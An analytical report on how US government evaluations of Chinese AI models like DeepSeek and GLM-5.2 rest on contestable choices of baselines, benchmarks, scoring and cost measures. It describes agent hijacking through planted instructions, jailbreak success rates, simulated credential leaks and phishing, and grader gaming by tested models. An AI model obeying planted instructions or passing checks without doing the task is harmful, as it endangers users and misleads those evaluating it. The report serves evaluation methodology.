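# How methodological choices in government AI model evaluations encode contestable judgments

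## How a government tests an AI model, and where judgment enters

A government evaluation of an AI model is a test that a state body runs or commissions and whose results inform policy or the public. Most of these tests use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Evaluators usually report how the model compares with another model, called the reference model or the baseline.

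Since 2025, the most prominent cases have been American tests of Chinese models, including DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi. Most of these are open-weight models, meaning that their developers publish the parameters (the numbers set during training) so that anyone with the hardware can download, run and modify the model. Developers of closed models keep the parameters private and sell access over the internet.

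Officials and journalists tend to summarize the results in a phrase, such as "eight months behind". To get those results, evaluators must decide which models to compare, what tasks to set, how long a model may work on each task and what counts as success. Competent people disagree about all of these decisions, some of which change the result a good deal.

### The testing bodies and their instructions

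In the United States, AI models are tested by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's measurement agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restructured it in June 2025, according to a hearing paper from the House Science Committee (2026). By November 2026 it had been renamed again, as shown on NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The tasks listed there include evaluating American and adversary systems and working to "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards". The same office therefore measures foreign models and promotes American interests. This gives readers a reason to examine its methods before accepting its findings, though it doesn't prove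 that the measurements are bad.

CAISI relies on developers' cooperation to test American models. It has had testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024 and added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. It can test open-weight Chinese models without an agreement because it can download them.

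CAISI's closest counterpart abroad is the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute. NIST's list of announcements shows that the two have tested models jointly, both before and after they were renamed. CAISI also runs many of its own tests in Inspect, a software package from UK AISI.

In July 2025, the Trump administration set out CAISI's tasks in the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). Under a heading on free speech and American values, the plan told CAISI to study frontier models (the most capable of their time) from the People's Republic of China (PRC) for censorship and agreement with Chinese Communist Party talking points, and "as appropriate, publish" the evaluations. In a passage on national security, it told CAISI to assess security vulnerabilities and "malign foreign influence" arising from adversaries' AI systems, and to compare the capability and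 adoption of American and adversary systems. The plan gave backdoors as an example of the dangers but did not define malign influence, so CAISI had to decide what would count as evidence of it.

### From the question to the published verdict

Written guidance for such tests is recent. In January 2026 CAISI published a draft for comment. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* lists the draft's three parts: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on that draft and covers the first two parts for outside evaluators, on behalf of ten members, including the United States and the United Kingdom. It leaves out the interpretation of results and tests of safeguards, and mostly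 leaves out tests of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Much of what has been controversial in the American reports falls in these areas.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is a convenient case for following the steps because CAISI disclosed much of its set-up. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai released on June 16, 2026.

Evaluators begin with a question, and according to the Network's guidance, the purpose of a test shapes every later decision. CAISI asked how GLM-5.2 compared with past frontier models from both countries. It could just as reasonably have asked whether the model was good and safe enough for a particular use, such as a small firm's customer service. The model's distance from the frontier would then hardly matter.

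The reference models in CAISI's main table of scores are three closed American models, Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and one Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. These are the right comparators for a race between countries. American open-weight models would have been more useful to a buyer who must keep data on its own machines, because that buyer cannot use the closed models.

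The choice of tasks can greatly affect how two models compare. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Opus 4.8 scored 90.9%. On PortBench, which requires a model to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language, they scored 41.7% and 60.7%. Z.ai had described GLM-5.2 as lying between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but CAISI placed it well below the older Opus 4.6 on its own software benchmark. PortBench is held-out, meaning that CAISI keeps the tasks from the public so that developers cannot train on them. Outsiders therefore cannot check the tasks either, and an evaluator could defend using public ones for that reason. Readers may also suspect that the evaluator picked the tasks after seeing the scores. In its report on DeepSeek V4, CAISI stated that it had committed to its suite beforehand, a partial form of pre-registration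 (recording a study's questions and methods before its results are known).

The evaluators then decide how to present the tasks to the model. For the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommends, and reported that scores were 5–10% lower without it. With the prompt, GLM-5.2 came second of the five models in the table on one of the three mathematics tests and third on another. If its scores were five points lower and the other models' scores were unchanged, it would come last on both. Evaluators could instead give every model the same neutral prompt. The Network's guidance allows either approach. Scoring must be the same for all models, but prompts may differ when the aim is to find the best a model can do.

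Evaluators also need to limit how much work a model may do. CAISI set the limit in tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, and gave less weight to tokens read than to tokens written. It allowed one million weighted tokens for PortBench and half a million for SWE-Bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. An equal budget in dollars would be just as defensible and would let a cheaper model work longer. CAISI notes that its SWE-Bench scores tend to be lower than other evaluators' and names the token budget as one likely reason.

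Evaluators must then grade the answers. In its tests of safeguards, CAISI used other language models to judge whether GLM-5.2 had fully complied with a harmful request. It also counted the relevant keywords in each answer. For the sensitive biology questions, it measured compliance and detail but not accuracy, so a fluent wrong answer could score the same as a correct one. Human specialists could have judged whether an answer would help anyone do harm, but they would have been slower and cost much more. Automated grading has other weaknesses. When CAISI searched the logs of its own agent tests, it found cases of solution contamination, where the answer had reached the model from outside, and of grader gaming, where the model passed the scoring program's checks without properly doing the task.

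CAISI combines many scores into one number using item response theory (IRT), a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. If model *i* has ability θᵢ and task *j* has difficulty δⱼ, the chance of success is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. On CAISI's published scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten, so the stronger model would solve about 91% of the tasks that the weaker one solves half the time. Reporting each field separately, the obvious alternative, gives a different result here. Across all fields, GLM-5.2 resembled GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, which puts it about six months behind. On cyber tasks alone, it resembled Opus 4.6, from February 2026, which puts it about four months behind.

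The same results can support more than one headline. CAISI opened its public summary with the finding that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. It could have opened with another finding from the assessment, that GLM-5.2 trailed the American frontier.

The last decision is whether to publish the results. The words "as appropriate" in the Action Plan leave this to officials. A rule requiring every completed evaluation to be published by a set date would be a workable alternative. Officials' discretion later became a subject of dispute because of a 2026 halt on publishing results and the White House's role in it.

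### How much evidence is enough

Even a careful evaluator cannot avoid some of these judgments. The philosopher of science Richard Rudner pointed out in 1953 that evidence never proves a hypothesis outright, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, we need to be far more certain that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers now call this problem inductive risk.

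Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject anything, because they can state a probability and leave the decision to whoever has to act on it. Rudner had anticipated this reply and answered that stating a probability already means accepting a claim about how strong the evidence is. In 2000, Heather Douglas extended the argument by showing that scientists risk error well before they reach a conclusion. In studies of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats, pathologists had to classify ambiguous liver slides. Pathologists who tended to call doubtful slides malignant would raise more false alarms, and those who tended not to would miss more cancers.

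AI evaluators regularly face the dioxin problem. To test for agent hijacking, an attack in which someone plants instructions in an email or document that an AI agent will read, CAISI tried 31 public attacks on each model and reported the success rate of whichever worked best. It chose the attack on one set of cases and measured it on another, so that luck would not inflate the figure. An average over all 31 would be lower and equally true. CAISI's rule makes sense if one worries most about declaring a vulnerable model safe, because real attackers will also look for the attack that works. Someone more worried about frightening firms away from a cheap and useful model might want the average reported too. The Network's guidance gives a more everyday example. A company that screens job applicants with AI may prefer to miss no strong candidate or to let through no weak one, and a good test of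 the software depends on which it wants.

Jeffrey's advice is still of some use. CAISI reports error bars and writes "probably", which leaves part of the decision to the reader. But the error bars depend on the choice of statistical model. NIST illustrated this with 22 frontier models on three benchmarks, and argued that a method called generalised linear mixed models often measures the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

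Douglas later argued that values can properly influence how much evidence people require, but should not substitute for evidence, as they do when people accept a conclusion because they welcome it. By that standard, an evaluator can properly set a strict bar for security, but should not set a stricter one for foreign models than for domestic ones when the stakes are the same.

### Whether a test measures what its name suggests

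Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about what the test is supposed to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers cannot observe traits such as intelligence or anxiety directly and have to argue that a questionnaire measures them. "Cyber capability", "safety" and "censorship" are also constructs that cannot be observed directly.

Benchmark designers often give no evidence that their benchmarks are valid. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences with the help of 29 experts. About 78% of the articles defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Just over half offered any evidence of validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages describe the field from which CAISI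 takes many of its public benchmarks, but not CAISI's own suite, because the sample excludes governments' private tests and benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to see whether tests with the same subject ranked the models alike. Capability tests mostly did, but tests of refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content often did not. The form of a test could matter more than its subject. Once they separated the benchmarks marked by a language model from all the others, a shared marking method strongly predicted agreement between two tests, and a shared subject no longer did. BBQ, a well-known bias test, ranked models more like a reasoning test when scored for accuracy. Desai and colleagues note that weak agreement among safety tests need not mean the tests are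 bad, because safety may have several parts.

Using the same basic form of IRT, they found that a single ability score predicted models' answers on pairs of capability tests almost as well as separate scores did, which lends some support to CAISI's single scale. However, they used only one-step tasks, and four of the nine capability benchmarks in the GLM-5.2 table are long agent tasks. A single scale looks much worse for safety, because models that did well at refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on tests of over-refusal, which measure whether a model turns down harmless ones. CAISI's safeguard tests of GLM-5.2 measured only the refusal of harmful requests, so a model that refuses too much would score well on them.

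In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI gave the model 30 plainly malicious cyber requests. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI added a public jailbreak, a wording meant to get around a model's trained refusals. CAISI also gave it ten tasks that required it to build working attacks on browser software step by step, without the malicious framing, and it never refused. Both tests measured cyber safeguards. CAISI published both results, but a report with only one of them would have left a quite different impression.

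### False results, misleading headlines and mismatched questions

Some objections to an evaluation claim that a result is false, for example because a configuration error impaired the model or because the grader gave an agent credit for a solution it found online. Repeating the test can settle these objections. CAISI guarded against configuration errors by reproducing Z.ai's own scores on two public benchmarks before relying on its installation of GLM-5.2.

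An accurate test result can also be presented misleadingly. CAISI's first DeepSeek report, in September 2025, covered three of that developer's models and found serious security weaknesses. In NIST's press release for the report, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, Lutnick declared that "American AI dominates" and that the findings showed why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". Tests of one developer's models cannot establish that about foreign AI in general. The fault lies in how the press release describes the results, so no new test would fix it. The report itself was more modest. MeriTalk quotes its disclaimer that including a model does not "assert their superiority over any other model", and its warning that the measurements have known limitations.

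A result can also be true and fairly headlined but not answer the reader's question. CAISI measured the capabilities of the American models in the GLM-5.2 table with their system-level safeguards (the filters and monitors that developers place around a model) turned off. That is the right way to find the most a model can do, but customers get the version with the filters on, which may decline some of the cyber work behind those scores.

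A contestable choice is not necessarily wrong or biased. The choices in the GLM-5.2 assessment did not all favour one side. Using Z.ai's own prompt raised its model's mathematics scores, while switching off the American models' filters removed an obstacle for its rivals. CAISI tested GLM-5.2's security without adding a filter. A careful company might have added one, but CAISI tested the model as a user would download it. A reader can prefer a different choice at any of these points without thinking that CAISI made a mistake or wanted a particular result. A charge of bias needs further evidence, such as a rule that changed between reports whenever the change suited the evaluator.

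## Which American models DeepSeek was compared with

On September 30, 2025, CAISI published its first report on DeepSeek, a 69-page evaluation of three of the company's models: R1, an update called R1-0528, and V3.1. It compared them with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, the cheaper GPT-5-mini and the open-weight gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. Many of the 19 benchmarks were public, including the tests of software repair, science and mathematics listed in Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek, thanks Trump* (2025). Others were private, and according to NIST, CAISI built them with universities and other federal agencies.

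All four American models came from the only two developers with which CAISI then had testing agreements. Even without agreements, it could have bought access to Google's or xAI's models or downloaded Meta's Llama. OpenAI had also been working with CAISI on the security of its agents, and wrote that the partnership was already benefiting users. CAISI had therefore helped strengthen the products of one company in the comparison. OpenAI's models had received more outside security testing than a typical American model, though that doesn't make the measurements wrong.

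CAISI also used different American models for different findings. For performance, it compared V3.1, DeepSeek's best model, with the best American one. For cost, it used GPT-5-mini, which it found 35% cheaper than V3.1 at a similar level of performance. For hijacking, it used GPT-5 and Opus 4. Each choice is defensible, but together the findings suggest an American model that is the most capable and also cheaper and more secure than DeepSeek's, and CAISI didn't show that any single model was all three. A firm that picks GPT-5-mini for its price can't assume that it resists hijacking as well as GPT-5 and Opus 4 did.

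DeepSeek scored below the best American models on almost every performance benchmark, but the gaps varied widely. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, DeepSeek's V3.1 scored 40% and GPT-5 scored 74%, according to Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. On SWE-Bench Verified, V3.1 scored 55% and the leading American models scored 63–67%. In science and general knowledge, their scores were nearly equal, according to the security news site iHLS.

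If CAISI had used gpt-oss as the reference, DeepSeek would have scored higher on most benchmarks. CAISI published scores for these models again in its December 2025 evaluation of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking, where DeepSeek V3.1 scored higher than gpt-oss on six of the eight benchmarks shown.

### The hijacking and jailbreaking results

CAISI tested hijacking with AgentDojo, a public framework in which agents work with simulated tools. It counts an agent as hijacked if the agent completes the attacker's task. Agents running on R1-0528 followed planted instructions 12 times as often, on average, as agents running on American frontier models. In the full report, those American models are GPT-5 and Opus 4. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login credentials, all inside the simulation.

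R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, so CAISI found a smaller gap by using it than it would have with either of the others. CAISI compared it with the average of two of the strongest American models then on sale.

NIST's press release gives the "twelve times" ratio without the rates behind it, so it doesn't show how often agents went wrong. The ratio could mean 12% against 1%, or 60% against 5%, and a company might accept the first and not the second. News reports give the rates for two of the attackers' tasks, which appear below with the main jailbreaking result. The hijacking figures come from Ticong and from Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

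| What the model did | DeepSeek | American models | Gap (percentage points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tried to send two-factor login codes to an attacker | 37% (R1) | 4% | 33 | about 9 |
| Sent phishing emails for an attacker | 48% (V3.1) | 0% (leading model) | 48 | none, since the divisor is zero |
| Answered malicious requests under a common jailbreak | 94% (R1-0528) | 8% | 86 | about 12 |

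An agent that tries to give away login codes in more than a third of attacks is unsafe to connect to a real mailbox, regardless of which model it is compared with. The phishing row also shows that ratios are unstable when the reference model almost never fails. One or two more failures by that model can halve the ratio, even though DeepSeek's behaviour hasn't changed.

In the jailbreaking tests, CAISI gave the models overtly malicious requests in areas such as harmful biology, hacking and other cybercrime. NIST reports the 8% for "U.S. reference models" without a breakdown by model. Ticong gives ranges of 95–100% for DeepSeek and 5–12% for the American models. NIST's 94% for DeepSeek is just below Ticong's range, so the two accounts probably draw on different parts of the results, but both show a very large gap. As in the GLM-5.2 tests, a model that answered a request did not necessarily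 give useful help.

The results for gpt-oss are the most revealing part of the report, but they got little attention. On hijacking, CAISI found that gpt-oss matched or exceeded the robustness of every DeepSeek model. The word "matched" suggests that at least one DeepSeek model did about as well. If CAISI had used gpt-oss as the reference, the twelvefold gap would probably have shrunk considerably and might have disappeared. On jailbreaking, the DeepSeek models still did worse than gpt-oss. Under a well-known technique, they helped with most of the malicious requests, and neither gpt-oss nor the American frontier models did.

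### What other comparisons would have shown

The best defence of CAISI's choice is that a developer picking a model in September 2025 had to choose among the models then available, which included GPT-5, Opus 4 and V3.1. If an agent gives away a customer's password, the customer is harmed no less because the model's maker had a small safety budget or because American models were just as bad two years earlier. The leading closed models are therefore appropriate references for a developer choosing a model.

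Buyers could choose other American models, however, and some were less secure. In a large public competition, with results published in March 2026, attackers tried to hijack agents running on 13 models. They succeeded in 8.5% of attempts against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 5.4% against DeepSeek V3.1, 2.0% against GPT-5 and 0.5% against Opus 4.5, a later Anthropic model than the one CAISI had tested. The competition used different attacks from CAISI's, so the two sets of rates can't be compared. But Gemini 2.5 Pro was already on sale when CAISI ran its evaluation, and including it could have changed the result considerably.

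For buyers who can't use closed products, the useful comparison is between DeepSeek and other open-weight models, and it helps to show how much openness reduces security. Comparing DeepSeek with GPT-5 can't show this, because the two also differ in developer, budget and country.

In *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025), Cisco's security researchers attacked eight open-weight models, including DeepSeek's V3.1, Meta's Llama 3.3, Mistral Large-2 from France and the smaller version of gpt-oss. Attacks spread over several messages succeeded two to ten times as often as single-message attacks. Their success rates ran from about 26% against a small Google model to about 93% against Mistral Large-2, with V3.1 in between. Weak resistance to jailbreaking was therefore common among open-weight models and not peculiar to Chinese ones. The wide range also suggests that much depends on how a developer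 trains its model, which fits CAISI's result for gpt-oss.

These success rates leave out another risk of open-weight models. As CAISI noted in the GLM-5.2 assessment, people who run such a model on their own machines can get around its safeguards, however well it resists jailbreaks. A determined criminal could do this to gpt-oss as well as to R1-0528, so the gap between 94% and 8% exaggerates how much harder gpt-oss is for that criminal to misuse. The gap is more informative for a company whose chatbot strangers will try to misuse, since they can only type requests. Hijacking is different because the user is the victim and doesn't want to remove any protection.

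Comparing DeepSeek with earlier American models would have helped to show how far its safety training lagged behind American practice. Cisco had published some evidence on this in early 2025. Its researchers ran an automated jailbreaking program on 50 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 harmful behaviours. The program found a jailbreak for all 50 requests when tested on R1. *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts* (Dyos, 2025) reported a rate of 26% for OpenAI's o1-preview.

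SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* also lists results for older and open American models. Jailbreak attempts succeeded on 96% of the requests with Llama 3.1 405B and 86% with GPT-4o, a closed model that OpenAI had released about eight months before R1. R1 and Llama differed by two requests out of 50, too few to show that either was weaker. On this test, R1's result was much closer to those of Llama and GPT-4o than to that of o1-preview.

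A historical comparison would have shown policymakers, without excusing DeepSeek, whether they were looking at a lasting trait of Chinese models or at a stage that American developers had recently left. Later evidence favours the second reading, at least for hijacking. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in 2026, none of the public hijacking attacks succeeded against it. CAISI also ran an automated system that kept searching for new attacks tailored to each model. The system needed more attempts to hijack GLM-5.2 than to hijack the other open-weight models, but fewer than it needed for the closed American ones.

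### Eric Hartford's critique

The best-known attack on the evaluation came from Eric Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. Hartford develops open-weight models, including the deliberately uncensored Dolphin series, so he has a stake in how governments treat them. He called the evaluation a "political hit piece".

Hartford's strongest argument is that CAISI showed that DeepSeek's models are easier to misuse than the best American products, but not that they contain backdoors, spy on users or send data to China. He thinks that poor resistance to jailbreaking mainly reflects a small budget for safety training, and that a comparison with Llama, Mistral and Falcon would have revealed a general weakness of open models. Because CAISI left those models out, readers could mistake a common engineering problem for a threat from an adversary. In his view, the Commerce Secretary's statement confirmed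 that the evaluation's purpose was industrial policy.

Hartford also distinguishes between using DeepSeek through the company's own app or paid service, through a trusted host, and on one's own machine. Only the first sends a user's prompts to servers in China. He accuses NIST of blurring these cases by counting downloads as a sign of growing adoption while warning of risks to national security. This is a fair criticism of the press release, which reports that downloads rose nearly 1,000% after January 2025 without explaining which risks apply to people who download the models. CAISI's tests were clearer on this point because, according to Ticong, CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from downloaded weights, so its security results describe the models and not DeepSeek's own service.

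Hartford is also wrong that CAISI "didn't compare to other open models", because it tested gpt-oss, which is open-weight. He could have accurately complained that CAISI included only one such model and that NIST left that model's separate results out of the press release. Elsewhere in the essay, he calls the larger version of gpt-oss "hilariously easy to jailbreak". CAISI found otherwise for the technique it used. Other techniques may work better, but Hartford gives no figures.

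He also writes that DeepSeek's models "allegedly cost more per token (no methodology provided)". CAISI compared what two models cost to reach a similar level of performance, and made no claim about the price per token. It also published its method, though one can dispute it. Daily Security Review describes the report's explanation of how CAISI paired the models and of the comparison's limits. When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 in 2026, it referred readers to an appendix of the 2025 report for its way of counting tokens.

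Hartford's description of the performance gap as slight also fits only some of the benchmarks. It is reasonable for science questions but not for Cybench, where GPT-5 solved nearly twice as many exercises as V3.1.

His most serious mistake concerns security. He invites readers to run DeepSeek on their own computers and watch the network traffic to see that the model sends nothing. This is a sensible check for one kind of spyware, but it doesn't test for hijacking. An agent has to be connected to email, files or the web to be very useful, and an attacker's instructions arrive through those connections. If the agent obeys them, it can send out a password even though the model runs on the owner's machine and its developer has no part in the attack.

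The complaint about secret benchmarks is partly right. Outsiders can rerun the public performance tests and the standard parts of AgentDojo, but not the scenarios CAISI wrote itself or its other private tests. CAISI had a sound reason to keep tasks private, so Hartford goes too far in concluding that such work is "advocacy research", but readers do have to take more on trust.

Hartford sensibly advises companies not to rely on a model's own refusals and to add a separate model that screens requests and answers. CAISI's 94% figure describes DeepSeek without such a filter, so a company that adds a good one should expect a lower figure.

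### How the findings reached Congress

NIST's full report names GPT-5 and Opus 4 as the frontier models in the hijacking comparison and gives the gpt-oss result beside theirs. The findings began to change in NIST's own press release, which kept the words "U.S. frontier models" but left out the names and the gpt-oss result. The release's heading for the finding is still accurate in stating that DeepSeek's models are "far more susceptible to agent hijacking attacks than frontier U.S. models".

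Lutnick's statement, which says "American AI dominates", appears above these findings in the release. It also calls the report a "groundbreaking evaluation of American vs. adversary AI" and describes DeepSeek as "trailing far behind", which is a fair description of the cyber results but a poor one of the science results. Lutnick added that the weakness "isn't just technical", although every security weakness that CAISI measured was technical. In a separate post on X, which Tom's Hardware quoted, he warned against "allowing our adversaries to control AI". The hijacking tests show a different danger, that anyone who can get a message in front of a DeepSeek agent may be able to control it. They give no evidence that DeepSeek or the Chinese government does so.

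Journalists changed the findings further. Tom's Hardware wrote in its headline that OpenAI and Anthropic "beat Chinese models across 19 different benchmarks", although CAISI had tested models from only one Chinese developer and claimed a lead on almost every benchmark, not all of them. MeriTalk dropped the word "frontier" from the hijacking result, which turned a comparison with GPT-5 and Opus 4 into a claim about American models in general. The gpt-oss result contradicts that claim. MeriTalk also changed the finding that the American model cost "35% less" into a claim that DeepSeek cost "35% more". The correct figure is about 54% more, so the error made DeepSeek look cheaper than CAISI had found.

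Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) repeated the word "frontier" and named GPT-5-mini as the cheaper model. It also reported that by October 3, Representative Darin LaHood was already using CAISI's report to support a ban on DeepSeek on government devices. The case for such a ban rests largely on where DeepSeek's app sends data, which CAISI's security tests of downloaded weights did not examine. In a 2026 post on hijacking, CAISI itself made the narrower claim that DeepSeek's models were more vulnerable than "leading U.S. models".

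On November 20, 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese models. The committees spent seven months on it and obtained documents or briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. In their foreword, the chairmen compare Chinese AI models to Huawei's network equipment, which spread because it was cheap and good enough and then cost billions of dollars to remove.

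The foreword relies on newer test results than those of 2025, but the model used for comparison still changes from one claim to the next. The chairmen cite an American developer's finding that the newest model from Zhipu, now called Z.ai, could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a closed model. They then cite NIST's finding that Zhipu's model was the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date. This second finding ranks the model among open-weight models, so it does not support the claim that the model had caught up with a closed American one. The chairmen also warn that anyone can strip the model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. That danger comes from publishing the weights, so American open-weight models share it.

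The committees did take up the comparison missing from NIST's 2025 press release. They found that companies adopt Chinese models because these are cheap, adaptable and close to the frontier, and that the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative "at the price and performance the market demands". Their first group of recommendations is headed "Build the American Alternative". Comparing DeepSeek with GPT-5 or Opus 4 gives these companies only part of the information they need, because they cannot download and adapt those two models.

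## Whether DeepSeek is cheaper or dearer

CAISI has published two cost comparisons between DeepSeek and OpenAI models, with opposite results. In September 2025, it found that GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek V3.1 at a similar level of performance across 13 benchmarks. On May 1, 2026, a week after DeepSeek V4 Pro came out, CAISI reported that it was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, a newer small model, on five of seven benchmarks. Depending on the benchmark, V4 Pro cost between 53% less and 41% more.

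Both findings can be right because both companies' models and prices had changed. The Princeton leaderboard page *DeepSeek V3.1 (August 2025)* lists that model at $0.60 per million input tokens, and CAISI used $1.74 for V4. OpenAI's input price for its small model rose from $0.25 for GPT-5 mini, according to the tracking site Price Per Token, to $0.75 for GPT-5.4 mini. CAISI compared two new products in 2026, so the findings don't show that Chinese AI in general went from expensive to cheap.

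CAISI also changed how it summarised the results, from an average in 2025 to a count and a range in 2026. Five cheaper results and two dearer ones within that range could give a simple average anywhere from about 32% cheaper to 4% dearer. Readers can work out the average from CAISI's chart, which shows the costs for each benchmark, but the headline finding doesn't include it.

The count also depends on the mix of benchmarks. Three of the seven are high-school mathematics contests, while software engineering and cyber have one each. When CAISI combined its capability scores, it gave every field equal weight, so the three mathematics tests together counted no more than the cyber test, but for cost it counted benchmarks. For a company that wants a coding agent, the software result is more useful than the count.

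### From token prices to the cost of a task

Developers charge separate prices for input, the text a model reads, and output, the text it writes. Output includes the model's reasoning, which the customer may never see. A model with a lower price per token can therefore cost more per task if it uses more tokens. For example, a model that costs half as much per token but uses three times as many tokens costs 50% more per task.

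This probably explains part of the 2025 result. Price Per Token lists V3.1 Terminus, a later revision of V3.1, as 48% cheaper than GPT-5 mini, assuming three input tokens for each output token. CAISI found the opposite order when it measured the cost of whole tasks. The revisions and prices may not match exactly, but the comparison shows how a critic using list prices and an evaluator using test logs can disagree without either making a mistake.

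In an extreme case reported by the consultancy Hexaware in *The Rate Card Stopped Predicting the Bill* (2026), hidden reasoning raised the cost of one evaluation from $109 to $2,767, although the visible answers stayed the same. Customers can usually choose how much a model reasons, which the newsletter SemiAnalysis describes as a trade-off between cost and capability. CAISI ran both V4 and GPT-5.4 mini at their highest reasoning settings. That suits a test of what the models can do, but a customer who uses a lower setting to save money could find a different cost gap, or even a different model cheaper.

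CAISI measures the end-to-end cost of a task, which is the price of all the tokens a model uses on it. It averages this cost only over the tasks that both models solve. Without this restriction, a model could look cheap by giving up quickly or rushing to wrong answers, and a model that solved more of the hard tasks would look expensive because hard tasks take longer.

However, the restriction leaves out all spending on failed attempts, and it affects some benchmarks far more than others. On the cyber benchmark, V4 and GPT-5.4 mini each solved about 32% of the tasks, so the cost comparison leaves out at least two-thirds of them. On OTIS-AIME, a mathematics test on which they scored 97% and 90%, it leaves out at most 13%.

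Suppose two agents solve the same 30 tasks out of 100, at $1 per task. On each of the other 70, the first agent stops after $0.50, while the second keeps trying until it reaches $5. CAISI's method would rate them as equally expensive, but their total bills would be $65 and $380, or about $2.17 and $12.67 per solved task. CAISI allowed agents up to a million weighted tokens on each cyber task, so failures could have been costly, but its published figures don't show which of the two models cost more on failed tasks.

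Customers also pay for retries and repairs. In *The frontier just got cheap*, the design firm ZURB recommends measuring the cost per accepted task, which is what a customer pays for each output that passes the customer's own checks. If a cheap model needs three attempts or a person to fix its work, a more expensive model that succeeds the first time may cost less overall. An evaluator could count the extra attempts but would have to guess the wages of whoever fixes the work.

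The testing firm Artificial Analysis uses another measure, the cost of running a model through its full set of tests. In August 2026 it put the cost at about three cents for V4 Flash, DeepSeek's smaller model, and $3.15 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek's V4-Flash is the cheapest well-known AI model to run*. This measure includes the cost of failed attempts but doesn't hold performance constant, so a hundredfold gap in cost may come with a large gap in quality.

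The Princeton leaderboard lists accuracy and cost separately and marks the models that offer the best available trade-offs between them. V3.1, for example, was marked for scoring 20% on a benchmark called CORE-Bench Hard at a cost of $12.55. Many customers would have no use for a model that fails four times out of five, and the table lets them see the accuracy alongside the cost. A similar table would have been useful in both CAISI reports.

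### How caching can reverse the order

At each step, an AI agent usually resends the whole conversation to the model, including any files it has read. The provider can store, or cache, its processing of the repeated part and charge less for it. In the prices CAISI used, cached input costs about 0.8% of the normal input price for V4 and 10% for GPT-5.4 mini. V4's normal input price is more than twice GPT-5.4 mini's, so which model is cheaper can depend on how much of the input is cached.

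In a hypothetical task, each model reads a million tokens and writes 20,000. If 90% of the input is cached, V4 costs about $0.257 ($0.174 for uncached input, $0.013 for cached input and $0.070 for output), which is 10% more than GPT-5.4 mini at about $0.233 ($0.075, $0.068 and $0.090). If 98% is cached, V4 costs $0.119, a third less than GPT-5.4 mini at $0.179. The two cost the same when about 92% of the input is cached.

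Whether a company reaches that level depends partly on how its engineers build the agent, because caching works only when the beginning of each request stays the same. CAISI ran V4 on rented cloud hardware and calculated costs by applying DeepSeek's published prices to the tokens, so its figures are not actual bills. A customer with the same tasks but different agent software could pay more or less than CAISI's figures.

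DeepSeek also changed its prices repeatedly. On April 27, four days before CAISI's report, it cut the cached price to a tenth and announced a 75% discount on V4 Pro until May 5, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek cuts V4-Pro prices by 75%* (2026). CAISI's prices include the cut but not the discount. DeepSeek later extended the discount to the end of May and then made it permanent, according to Engadget's *DeepSeek permanently reduces the price of its flagship V4 model* (2026). All three prices on DeepSeek's website were then a quarter of those CAISI had used. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* lists higher prices for the August 2026 version of V4 Pro, with separate peak and off-peak rates.

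The table applies each set of prices to the invented task. The first three columns of figures are in dollars per million tokens. The launch price for cached input is ten times the reduced price.

| Price list | Uncached input | Cached input | Output | Task cost, 90% cached | Task cost, 98% cached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
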